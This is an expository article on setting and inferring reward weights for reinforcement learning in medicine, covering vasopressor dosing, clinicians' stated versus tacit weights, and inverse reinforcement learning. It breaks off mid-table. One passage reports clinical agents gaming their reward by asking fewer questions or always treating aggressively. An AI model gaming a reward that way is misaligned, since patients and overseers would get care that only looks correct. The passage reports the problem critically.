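# Learning Reward Weights from Clinicians' Decisions

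## Rewards with several parts, and what the weights do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations that follow. Medical researchers use it mainly to work out treatment recommendations, such as how much of a drug to give this hour or when to take a patient off a ventilator. The program tries to make a single number, the reward, as large as possible over time. Most treatments have several goals and some harms, so designers usually build the reward by adding up several measurable parts, called reward components. They give each component a reward weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. The weights may balance blood pressure against kidney damage, or an early end to ventilation against the risk of having to restart it. Clinicians make these trade-offs every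 day but rarely express them as numbers, so researchers have tried to infer the weights from clinicians' decisions.

### One patient, hour by hour

In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) develops a treatment rule for intensive care patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels to raise blood pressure). The rule was developed from the records of 3,608 patients, with each hospital stay divided into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours. The patient's *state* at each step consists of 14 changing measurements (vital signs, laboratory results, organ support) and fixed facts such as age and weight. The *action* is the choice at that step to either start vasopressin (a second vasopressor) or hold off. A *policy*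 is a rule for which action to take in each state, and a *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of one patient's states and treatments.

Each hour brings some reward, and the program looks for the policy with the largest expected total. Later rewards count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor, γ, for each hour of delay. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ at 0.99, so a reward 24 hours away keeps about 79% of its value and one 120 hours away about 30%. With γ at 0.90, the reward 24 hours away would keep only 8%. Discounting therefore acts partly like a weight, because it reduces the reward for survival more than the reward for a good blood pressure reading, which comes earlier.

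The quantity that decides between treatments is the value Q(s, a). As Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, define it, this is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

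where r is the reward for the present step, s′ is the next state and the expectation 𝔼 averages over the states that might come next. Suppose that starting vasopressin brings a reward of 1 this hour and leads to a state worth 10. Its Q-value is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If waiting brings 2 this hour but leads to a state worth only 8, its Q-value is 9.92, and the policy starts the drug despite the poorer first hour.

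### Adding the parts together

The usual way to combine several goals is a linear reward,

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

where each f is a reward component and each w its weight. Kalimouttou and colleagues used five components: death in hospital, blood pressure, the norepinephrine dose, changes in lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and the SOFA score, which grades organ failure from 0 to 24. They fixed the five coefficients in advance. That is common practice. In *medDreamer* (2025), a system for sepsis and ventilation, the sepsis reward also runs on constants that clinicians chose beforehand.

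A linear reward still leaves the designer some freedom, because a component can itself be a curved function of a measurement. MedGym, the set of test problems in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes a low-blood-pressure problem whose reward is flat while mean arterial pressure stays between 65 and 80 mmHg. The penalty for vasopressors grows with the square of the dose, and a penalty for lactate starts only above 2.0 mmol/L. The reward is flat in that pressure range because, if more pressure always earned more reward, the program could do best by giving the maximum dose. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, argue for linear rewards on the grounds that people can interpret them and computers can handle them, with any curvature moved into the components. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical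 Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that some human preferences do not fit a weighted sum. For example, a doctor might worry about the kidneys only once survival looks likely, and a weighted sum would miss this unless the designer built that condition into a component.

There is also a mathematical convenience. For any fixed policy, the Q-value of the whole reward is the weighted sum of the Q-values of its parts,

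$$Q(s,a) = w_1 Q_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k Q_k(s,a)$$

because sums and averages pass straight through a linear formula. The weights that apply to one hour's reward thus apply unchanged to its long-run consequences, and it is possible to see what weights do by looking at a single decision.

### Learning from records

A program can make millions of bad moves while learning a game, but nobody can allow that with patients. Most medical work therefore relies on offline data, which are past records that a method must learn from without trying out treatments. This affects how a reward behaves. Riachi and colleagues describe a sepsis study by Raghu and colleagues (2017) that penalised high SOFA scores. The learned policy then recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) suggested that this happened because severely ill patients have high scores and also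 receive aggressive treatment. In the data, the treatment therefore always came with a penalty, and there were no untreated patients of the same severity to show that the alternative was worse.

Much of the research draws on MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that is open to credentialed researchers. *MIMIC-IV* (2024), by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, describes the current version, which covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 and includes measurements, laboratory results, fluids, drugs and procedures. To protect privacy, the maintainers replace identities with random numbers and shift all of a patient's dates by the same amount, which keeps the intervals between events correct. The older *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (2016), by Johnson, Pollard and Mark, holds data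 on over forty thousand patients from 2001 to 2012. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset on insulin dosing, ranks the sepsis cohort that Raghu and colleagues extracted from MIMIC-III among the most influential benchmarks for offline learning in healthcare.

MIMIC has drawbacks for inferring clinicians' priorities. It reflects the habits of one hospital. It also makes it hard to separate one doctor's trade-offs from another's, because the staff identifier on an intensive-care entry marks the person who typed it in, and that person may not have chosen or carried out the treatment.

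### A vasopressor dose and its break-even weight

Suppose now that a doctor must choose between a lower and a higher vasopressor dose. Compared with the lower dose, the higher one raises the chance of adequate blood pressure by 0.30 and the chance of kidney injury by 0.10. (The numbers are invented, and the kidney stands in for whatever harm is at stake. The MedGym designers name a loss of blood supply to the gut and rising lactate as the harms of too much vasopressor. In the vasopressin study, patients whose treatment matched the learned rule in fact had lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy.)

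Put weight w on adequate blood pressure and 1 − w on avoiding kidney injury. The higher dose gains 0.30w and loses 0.10(1 − w), so it is better when

$$0.30w > 0.10(1-w), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > 0.25.$$

The two doses tie at w = 0.25. In general, if a treatment adds g to the chance of the benefit and h to the chance of the harm, the break-even weight is h/(g + h).

Only the relative size of the weights matters. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same recommendations as 1 and 3, or 100 and 300, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales all the Q-values equally and doesn't change their order. Shi and Knox describe the weights as an arrow of which only the direction matters, so k weights amount to k − 1 free numbers. Making the weights sum to 1 is a convenient way to pick one arrow for each direction. The break-even point is a ratio of 0.25 to 0.75, so the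 higher dose is worth giving as long as achieving adequate pressure matters more than a third as much as avoiding a kidney injury.

That sentence makes sense only because both components are probabilities of an event. If the designer records kidney injury in percentage points instead, the harm is 10 rather than 0.10, the break-even condition becomes 0.30w > 10(1 − w), and the break-even weight rises from 0.25 to 0.97. If the designer leaves the kidney component alone and measures blood pressure by hours in range, and the higher dose adds six such hours, the break-even weight falls to about 0.016. No clinical judgement has changed in either case. A weight applies to one unit of its component, so it can't be read as a measure of importance without knowing the unit. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), a method that takes its weights from patients'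 questionnaire answers, treats the ratio of the weights on efficacy and toxicity as how much more the patient cares about one than the other. That reading is misleading unless the two scales are comparable.

A small change in w can also reverse a recommendation. Here is the same choice for three imaginary patients, as w moves from 0.24 to 0.26:

| Patient | Added chance of adequate pressure | Added chance of kidney injury | Break-even w | Better dose at w = 0.24 | Better dose at w = 0.26 |
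|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient above | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Lower | Higher |
| Robust kidneys | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Higher | Higher |
| Kidneys already failing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Lower | Lower |

Only the first patient's treatment changes. Raising w from 0.30 to 0.90 would change nothing for that patient, which is a simple example of why Hayes and colleagues warn that outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. Engineers who tune a reward by making small changes to its weights may see no effect for many steps and then a sudden one.

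A reversal matters more the further the doctor's real weight is from the boundary. At w = 0.26 the higher dose is better by only 0.004, so choosing the lower dose by mistake makes almost no difference by the doctor's own standard. If the doctor's real weight is 0.50, the higher dose is better by 0.10, and a program using 0.24 will choose the wrong dose for every patient of this kind. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, designed a decision aid around this point. Their method computes the range of weights for which each treatment is the best choice, instead of asking for weights and returning one treatment. They applied it to schizophrenia treatment, with symptoms, weight gain and quality of life as the components. A decision maker close to a boundary can see that two treatments are about equally good and choose between them by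 cost or dosing schedule.

In the main analysis of the vasopressin study, treatment that matched the learned rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights on all five reward components. An estimate can lose significance just by becoming less precise, so this doesn't show that equal weights produced a bad policy, but the main finding does depend on coefficients that somebody chose beforehand. Equal weights aren't a neutral choice either, because what counts as equal depends on the units of each component.

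### The Pareto front

Designers can postpone choosing weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every component and better on at least one, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. In the vasopressor example, both doses are on the front because the higher dose is better for blood pressure and the lower dose is better for the kidneys. A third dose that raised blood pressure less than the higher dose and caused more kidney injury would not be on the front, so designers could reject it without choosing weights.

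A policy can be on the front without being the best choice under any set of weights, as Riachi and colleagues point out. For example, suppose a middle dose adds 0.12 to the chance of adequate pressure and 0.05 to the chance of kidney injury, compared with a lower dose. Neither the lower dose nor a higher one beats it on both counts. But it is better than the lower dose only when w is above 0.29, and better than the higher dose only when w is below 0.22, so no value of w makes it the best of the three. A doctor who regularly chose it would be making a defensible compromise that a linear reward on these two components could not reproduce.

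Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tried to learn policies along the front from MIMIC-IV, with survival and length of stay as the two components. They object that a policy trained with fixed weights of 0.7 on survival and 0.3 on length of stay is no use to a unit that wants 0.5 and 0.5. They therefore trained programs that take the weights as an input, so that a clinician can change them without retraining. It is hard to tell from old records whether the resulting policies are any better. With all the weight on survival, their favoured program scored 0.91 and a conventional fixed-weight program 0.66 under one standard estimation method, but 0.53 and 0.57 under another. A clinician at the bedside also still has to choose the weights in order to pick one point on the front.

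### Three kinds of evidence about the weights

If clinicians cannot state the weights, it may be possible to infer them from what clinicians do. The most plentiful evidence is the treatment they give. A doctor acts as though w were above 0.25 when choosing the higher dose for the patient above, and below 0.25 when choosing the lower dose. Inverse reinforcement learning extends this reasoning to whole trajectories, inferring a reward on the assumption that the doctor's behaviour is aimed at it. Because doctors sometimes pick the worse option, many methods assume only that they are more likely to pick better ones (the noisy-choice model). Even a long run of decisions is usually consistent with a range of weights.

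Weights can also be inferred from plans that experts have accepted, especially in radiotherapy, where software balances the dose to the tumour against the dose to nearby organs and a clinician approves the result. Inverse optimisation searches for the weights that would make the approved plan the best available.

Researchers can also show a clinician two patient courses, real or made up, and ask which went better. Preference-based learning then fits a reward to the answers. Under a linear reward, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a dividing line, much as the break-even point does for a dose. Shi and Knox construct their pairs from scratch so that each answer rules out about half of the remaining weights.

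## Why clinicians find it hard to state the weights

Asking clinicians for the weights would be simpler than inferring them, but their answers are often poor guides to what they decide. A doctor asked to rate the importance of blood pressure from 0 to 10 will give a number. But doctors have limited insight into their own decisions, and "How important is it?" is a badly posed question.

### Importance depends on the options

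Reward weights set an exchange rate between a unit of one component and a unit of another. In an invented example, a doctor would accept one extra percentage point of risk that a patient has to go back on the ventilator in exchange for six fewer hours on it. Stopping early would save one patient 48 hours and add 2 points of risk. The doctor would stop early, because those hours are worth 8 points at this rate. For another patient, stopping early would save 6 hours, worth only 1 point, and add 10 points of risk, so the doctor would wait. Asked which goal matters more, the doctor could truthfully say "time" after the first patient and "risk" after the second, even though the exchange rate hasn't changed.

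Doctors' ratings do seem to shift from case to case. Dahl and Gulbrandsen (2006), in *Eliciting Decision Weights from Clinicians*, studied the decision to order a chest X-ray for a child with suspected bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. At each decision the clinician filled in a one-page form with the child's temperature, oxygen saturation and general condition, and rated how important each had been. Dahl and Gulbrandsen wanted to know if these ratings could serve as the coefficients of a logistic regression, which models the probability of an X-ray as

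$$P(\text{X-ray}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

where each x is a clinical finding and each b a fixed coefficient. For that to work, the ratings would have to stay roughly constant from child to child, and they didn't. Clinicians tended to rate a finding as important when it supported what they had just decided. If the child had a fever and the clinician ordered an X-ray, temperature was important and a normal general condition was not. Dahl and Gulbrandsen concluded that clinicians were using the ratings to explain their decision. They report no sample size, so it is hard to say how strong the effect is.

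The ratings could still be honest, and even accurate, if clinicians were rating how much each finding contributed to a decision rather than its weight. In a logistic model, a finding's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by how far the finding is from normal. Temperature contributes a lot to the decision about a child with a fever and nothing to the decision about a child with a normal temperature, although its coefficient is the same for both. A designer who used these contributions as reward weights would get the wrong reward.

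### Comparing what doctors say with what they decide

Psychologists developed judgement analysis to measure how much each piece of information influences a person's decisions. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990), in *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, describe how it works in medicine. The researcher writes a set of "paper patients", short case descriptions that differ in a fixed list of facts, called cues. A doctor gives each case a score, such as the likelihood of prescribing a drug. The researcher then fits a linear regression to that one doctor's scores,

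$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

and rescales each coefficient by the spread of its cue and the spread of the scores, so that cues in different units become comparable:

$$\beta_j = b_j \times \frac{\mathrm{SD}(x_j)}{\mathrm{SD}(y)}$$

These β values are the doctor's *tacit weights*. The researcher also asks the doctor how much each cue counted and compares these *stated weights* with the tacit ones.

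Rescaling removes the problem of units, but a cue's tacit weight still goes up if the researcher makes the cue vary more widely across the cases, even though the doctor is reasoning as before. Cue weights also aren't reward weights. A doctor who is readier to prescribe to diabetic patients may believe that the drug helps them more, or may care more about preventing their heart attacks, and the regression can't separate belief from value. Still, doctors who can't say how much a visible fact affected their decision seem unlikely to be better at saying how much weight they gave to the goals behind it.

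The weights clinicians state usually predict their judgements poorly. In work on rheumatologists that Kirwan and colleagues review, models fitted to one set of cases explained 88% of the variation in the doctors' judgements of new patients. The weights the doctors gave after finishing all their judgements explained 34%. Stated weights may predict no better than giving every factor equal weight. In another study, two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients held similar beliefs about how they judged the severity of arthritis, but their decisions on 50 paper patients showed that one relied heavily on the patient's own overall assessment and the other ignored it.

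Clinicians judge paper patients much as they judge real ones. When rheumatologists judged paper versions of patients they had seen some weeks earlier, their scores typically had a correlation of 0.9 with their original scores. For 98 family practitioners ordering tests, the correlation between the model's predictions and their choices in practice was 0.74.

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, applied the method to cholesterol-lowering drugs. Thirty-five general practitioners (GPs) around Plymouth, England, read 130 imaginary cases with 13 cues each and rated how likely they would be to prescribe, from 0% to 100%. They were to assume that the patient had received the usual advice on diet and smoking at least six months before. Afterwards, an interviewer went through the cues with each GP and asked which way each one had influenced their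 decisions and how strongly, from 0 to 10.

Thirty-three doctors gave usable decisions and 34 gave interviews. This is how their answers compare for seven of the cues:

| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe | Said less likely | Decisions showed more likely | Decisions showed less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
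| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Smoking | 11 | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Higher body weight | 5 | 21 | 0 | 8 |

The last two columns count only statistically significant effects. Nearly every doctor claimed to take family history into account, but it had a significant effect on the decisions of only seven. Diabetes had a median stated weight of 7, the same as family history, but influenced almost three times as many doctors. Evans and colleagues think that the doctors knew the medical facts well, but that combining so many of them in one judgement by intuition was too hard.

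Doctors were usually right when they said they had not used a cue, but their claims to have used one were unreliable. A reward designer could therefore put some trust in clinicians who say that a component can be left out, but much less in the weights they give the remaining components.

### Whether doctors recognise their own weights

Doctors may know their weights but be unable to express them as numbers. In the first experiment of *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British GPs tried to pick out their own weights from sets describing their own and other doctors' prescribing. They were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their decisions. If they had only been remembering what they told the interviewer, the stated weights should have been easier to identify.

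A doctor can also do fairly well on such a test without knowing the weights. In a doctoral thesis on GPs' decisions, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) points out that a doctor could reject any set that gives weight to a cue the doctor never uses, or look for the set that ranks the right cue first. That is enough to pick out the right set, but a program that must trade one goal against another also needs the size of each weight.

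Harries also tested what doctors' ratings reflect. Thirty GPs saw 100 cases in which every cue was hidden until they chose to reveal it. For the 19 doctors in the main comparison, the weights they had stated in an earlier round correlated on average 0.65 with how often they looked at each cue, but only 0.46 with how much the cue affected their decisions. The doctors seemed to be reporting what they had paid attention to. Harries allows that they may instead have looked at the cues they thought ought to matter and then rated those same cues highly.

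Harries excluded ten of the other doctors because their tacit weights in the second round did not correlate significantly with those in the first. This suggests that some doctors don't have a stable set of weights to report. With only 13 weights per doctor, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so some of the ten may have changed less than it appears. The judgements themselves can be quite steady. Kirwan and colleagues describe seven physicians whose judgements of identical cases a year apart had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.76 for duplicates judged on the same occasion.

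### Delay, interaction and disagreement

Some treatments take years to show their benefit, and doctors weigh the same facts differently when they look ahead. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, sent 28 Irish GPs a booklet with 34 versions of one patient with chronic back pain. The versions differed in mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. For each version, the GPs judged the case's current severity and the risk of future disability. For current severity, half of the GPs gave the largest weight to pain and none gave it to motivation. For future disability, 39% gave the largest weight to motivation and only 14% gave it to pain. One GP put 98% of the weight on pain when judging current severity and 22% when judging future disability.

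The linear model also fitted the forecasts less well than the judgments of current severity, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.74 against 0.80. Dwyer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that forecasting is harder and that GPs have no explicit framework for it. A lower R² can also mean that doctors used the facts in a consistent way that the model missed. In either case, a clinician who gives a single weight for "pain" has not said what period it applies to, and defining a reward that adds up hours or months of treatment requires that information.

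Goals can also interact. In another of Harries's experiments, 36 GPs judged 100 imaginary patients twice, once for their risk of heart disease and once for how likely the GP would be to prescribe. The GPs prescribed only to patients they rated as high-risk, but not to all of them. Other facts, such as smoking, could decide whether a high-risk patient got a prescription, but made no difference for everyone else. A doctor who decides this way has no single weight for smoking to state, because the weight is zero for some patients and possibly large for others. A regression over all the cases gives a weight in between.

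These doctors agreed more about who was at risk than about whom to treat, which suggests that they differed in their values. Their beliefs about the facts also played some part. No doctor's risk judgements correlated above 0.32 with a standard risk calculator, and many doctors rated younger patients as being at higher risk, whereas the calculator rated older patients as being at much higher risk. The calculator was an imperfect standard for comparison because it used only six of the cues.

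The clearest disagreement over values concerned smokers. In the Plymouth study, 11 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe to a smoker than to a non-smoker with the same cholesterol level, and three were significantly more likely to. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, which is a medical reason to treat. But some doctors said that treating the cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient still smoked. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient gave up, and a common view was "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?" Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, found the same split when 20 GPs thought aloud about six cases. The average weight on smoking in the Plymouth study, −0.09, describes neither group well, and a program that used it would weight smoking as few of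 the doctors did. The Plymouth doctors were also divided over the patient's wishes. Sixteen were more likely to prescribe to a patient who wanted the drug, and 17 showed no significant effect.

Discussing their decisions may not help clinicians agree much. Kirwan and colleagues describe two clinicians who wanted to agree on which patients to admit to an arthritis trial. Their judgements of 90 paper patients had a correlation of 0.63. After they discussed those decisions for an hour, the correlation on new cases was 0.64. After another hour looking at graphs of both sets of tacit weights, it rose to 0.76. A study of two clinicians is limited evidence, but it suggests that a panel asked to agree on reward weights would do better if its members first saw how they weigh things in practice.

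### How much of the gap could be an artefact

Comparing stated with tacit weights assumes that the tacit weights are right. They come from a linear model, and if a doctor decides in some other way, the model could be wrong and the doctor's account right. Harries calls this the confounded rating hypothesis. In Harries's example, a doctor first asks whether a patient needs the drug on clinical grounds. If so, the doctor then considers whether the patient wants it. The patient's attitude can settle the decision, so the doctor rates it as important. But if few of the patients need the drug, their attitude rarely affects the decision and the regression gives it a small weight.

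This is a serious objection, especially as the prescribing experiment found decisions of this kind. But Harries reanalysed that experiment and rejected the hypothesis as an explanation for the over-rated cues. The rheumatologists' judgements also count against it. If a linear model explains 88% of the variation in their judgements of new patients, only 12% is left for non-linear reasoning to explain, and the stated weights fell short by much more than that. Linear models often fit non-linear judgements well, though, so a good fit doesn't prove that the doctors were adding up cues in their heads. The results also vary by task. Harries cites a study of psychological profiles in which a linear model was best for 12 judges and some non-linear model was best for 16.

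Correlated cues are another possible source of error. Patients with diabetes are often overweight too. If the two nearly always occur together, a regression can't separate their effects on the doctor's decision, and chance variation in the data determines how the weight is split between them. Evans and colleagues avoided this by generating the cases at random, so that no two cues had a correlation above 0.20, though this made the cases somewhat less realistic. Hospital records can't be randomized this way, so the problem is worse for methods that infer weights from real treatment.

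The counts of significant effects also exaggerate the gap. With 130 cases, 13 cues and a model that explains about half the variation, a tacit weight has to be at least about 0.13 to reach significance. Some doctors who seemed to ignore family history may have given it a small weight that the study could not detect.

The GP studies may also have given doctors too much to consider. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 30 studies that inferred weights from paper cases, and cites a rule of thumb of no more than six to eight facts per case. The GP studies used 13 facts per case, and 130 cases was the largest number in the review. The limited evidence suggests that overload makes respondents' answers less reliable but doesn't shift them on average, which would again make real influences harder to detect. Tacit weights describe how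 doctors decide, even when they decide badly, but only six of the 30 studies compared the weights with any outside standard, such as a guideline or the results of a clinical study.

Allowing for all this, the gap looks smaller than the Plymouth table suggests but still too large to ignore. The comparison on new patients, which doesn't depend on significance tests, is the strongest evidence that stated weights are unreliable.

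### Rewards set by hand

Designers usually set the weights themselves, as in the vasopressin study. Riachi and colleagues note that designers understand goals expressed in words or in examples of good treatment, but cannot always tell whether a program trained on a given reward will achieve them.

The simplest choice is to reward only the final outcome. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, report that earlier work on sepsis and ventilation gave +100 for survival and −100 for death. They found no earlier outcome reward for dialysis, so they used the same values there as a comparison. Only the relative sizes of rewards matter, so the figure of 100 makes no difference until designers add rewards for hourly progress. An improvement worth 1 point then counts for a hundredth as much as survival. Xu and colleagues write that the final reward often overwhelms the hourly ones, and that the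 choice of weights is largely ad hoc.

Other rewards contain exchange rates that few clinicians would think of stating. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a program on a simulated tumour, with the reward

$$r = -\frac{d}{400} + \frac{c - 5h}{100{,}000}$$

where d is the day's radiation dose in grays, c is the number of cancer cells killed and h is the number of healthy cells killed. One healthy cell therefore counts as much as five cancer cells, and one gray of radiation costs as much as 250 cancer cells are worth. The formula comes from an earlier paper by other researchers.

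The reward in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* (2023) multiplies the probability of controlling the tumour by the probability of avoiding complications in healthy tissue, instead of adding them with weights. Avoiding complications is therefore worth more when tumour control is likely. In lung cancer, the reward also includes a bonus of 2 points if tumour control is above 70% and complications are below 17.2%, or 1 point if control is above 50% and complications are below 50%. A plan with 71% control and 17.1% complications scores 0.71 × 0.829 + 2, or about 2.59, while a plan with 95% control and 18% complications scores 0.95 × 0.82 + 1, or about 1.78. The first plan scores higher even though its tumour control is 24 percentage points lower and its complication rate is less than one point lower. It is hard to imagine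 a doctor endorsing that trade if asked directly.

Designers do consult clinicians, but clinicians may suggest what to measure without giving any weights. For *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* (2018), a study of sepsis treatment, clinical colleagues recommended using the patient's log odds of dying in hospital as a penalty at each step. These log odds were estimated with a statistical model fitted to patient data, which weights each measurement by how well it predicts death. This avoids asking anyone about trade-offs, but it leaves out everything patients and doctors care about apart from survival. According to the paper, relatively little clinical literature addresses what sepsis treatment should optimise.

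The choice of weights can greatly change which policies look good. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained programs to set ventilators, using data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions of Dutch patients with covid-19. The reward combined hourly measures, such as blood oxygen, with final results, such as survival and length of stay. Nobody knew the right balance, so they trained with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well when scored with the reward they had been trained on. When the researchers scored those policies with the other five weightings, 44% no longer performed well. Some of this may be overfitting, since the best of so many policies will include some that scored well by luck. A policy that performs well under all six weightings is a safer choice, but the test can't show which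 weighting is right.

A fixed reward may also fail to transfer between groups of patients, even within one database. Xu and colleagues drew this conclusion after trying to use a published ventilation reward based on days free of the ventilator. In their patients it gave signals too rarely to train a program well, so they replaced it. They made this remark about setting up a comparison and did not test it as a hypothesis, so it counts as one example.

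Xu and colleagues' solution is to have a language model write the reward as computer code, with clinicians checking which measurements it selects. On sepsis, the resulting policies scored −12.4, against −45.3 for policies trained on survival alone and −17.7 for a combined reward designed by hand. But Xu and colleagues calculated these scores with another reward, written by a different language model. The comparison therefore shows which policies do well by that model's weights, but not whether clinicians would accept those weights.

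*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) covers programs that gather information over several steps before acting. Training improved some and made others worse, depending on the task, the starting policy and the reward's structure. A program could raise its average score by asking fewer questions or by choosing aggressive treatment in every case, without learning the careful procedure the reward was meant to encourage.

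*Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is now the bottleneck for this kind of medical research because healthcare, unlike a game, has no natural score. Basu and colleagues want researchers to benchmark reward designs and publish them as contributions in their own right. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) goes further, arguing that weights contain value judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs that better engineering can't remove. Zhao wants every study to report who chose the reward and to make sensitivity to the weights a primary analysis. If a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the study has found a problem with its reward rather than the best treatment.

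Zhao also warns against using large penalties to represent things that a program must never do. If a forbidden dose carries a 100-point penalty, the program will still give it whenever the expected gain elsewhere is more than 100 points, so absolute limits need to be separate rules.

Zhao writes that learning the reward from people's preferences might make it easier to specify but would not remove the value judgement. A program that learned from the Plymouth doctors would have examples from some who held smoking against a patient and others who saw it as a reason to prescribe, and somebody would still have to decide which doctors it should follow.

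## Inferring weights from treatment trajectories

Treatment records show what clinicians did, whether or not anyone could explain their decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would account for these records. Each recorded expert trajectory is called a *demonstration*. Three procedures published between 2004 and 2008 remain the usual starting points. Their inventors tested them on simulated driving, taxi routes and artificial decision problems, and medical researchers adopted them later.

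### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Their procedure looks at how much of each reward component a policy collects over time. For a policy π, these discounted totals are its *feature expectations*,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t f(s_t)\right]$$

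where f(s) lists the values of all the components in state s. Under a linear reward, the value of the policy is the weighted sum w · μ(π). A policy that nearly matches the expert's total on every component must therefore nearly match the expert on any weighted sum of them:

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|$$

This holds for the expert's real weights too, even though nobody knows them. The procedure searches for such a policy as follows.

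1. Average the demonstrations to estimate the expert's totals, μ_E. Pick any starting policy and work out its totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, work out its totals and go back to step 2.

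Abbeel and Ng proved that the search always stops and that, with enough demonstrations, it produces a policy (or a random mixture of several) that does almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. With five components and a discount factor of 0.99, their formula requires about 21,000 trajectories for 95% confidence that the shortfall is at most 5% of the largest possible total reward. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments on a grid of squares needed far fewer.

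The guarantee covers performance but not the weights. With the first patient from the vasopressor example, the doctor might always give the higher dose while the search starts from a policy of always giving the lower one. The doctor's totals would then differ from that policy's by +0.30 on adequate pressure and −0.10 on avoiding kidney injury. The widest-margin weights point in this direction, at about 0.95 and −0.32. The best policy under these weights always gives the higher dose, as the doctor does, so the search stops, even though the reward it found treats kidney injury as a benefit. If the designer forbids negative weights, the weights become 1 and 0, and the reward ignores kidney injury.

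Something similar happened in the driving experiments, where one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned policy did the same, but the learned weights were −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although the driver had never entered either.

### The noisy-choice model

In the noisy-choice model, which allows for occasional mistakes, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

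$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

The number α sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With two actions, the formula reduces to the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, and only the difference between their values matters.

At w = 0.5, where the higher vasopressor dose is better by 0.10, a doctor with an α of 10 chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. At w = 0.26, where the gap is only 0.004, the probability is 51%. Under this model, then, doctors choose almost at random between options of nearly equal value and rarely choose one that is much worse.

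To infer w, a researcher runs this calculation in reverse. Suppose that a doctor gave the higher dose to 73 of 100 such patients. That fixes α times the gap at about 1, but many pairs of α and w satisfy this. Here are three of them, with what each predicts for the other two imaginary patients from the earlier table:

| Assumed α | w that fits the 73% | Higher dose, robust kidneys | Higher dose, kidneys already failing |
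|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 75% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 80% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.375 | 88% | 10% |

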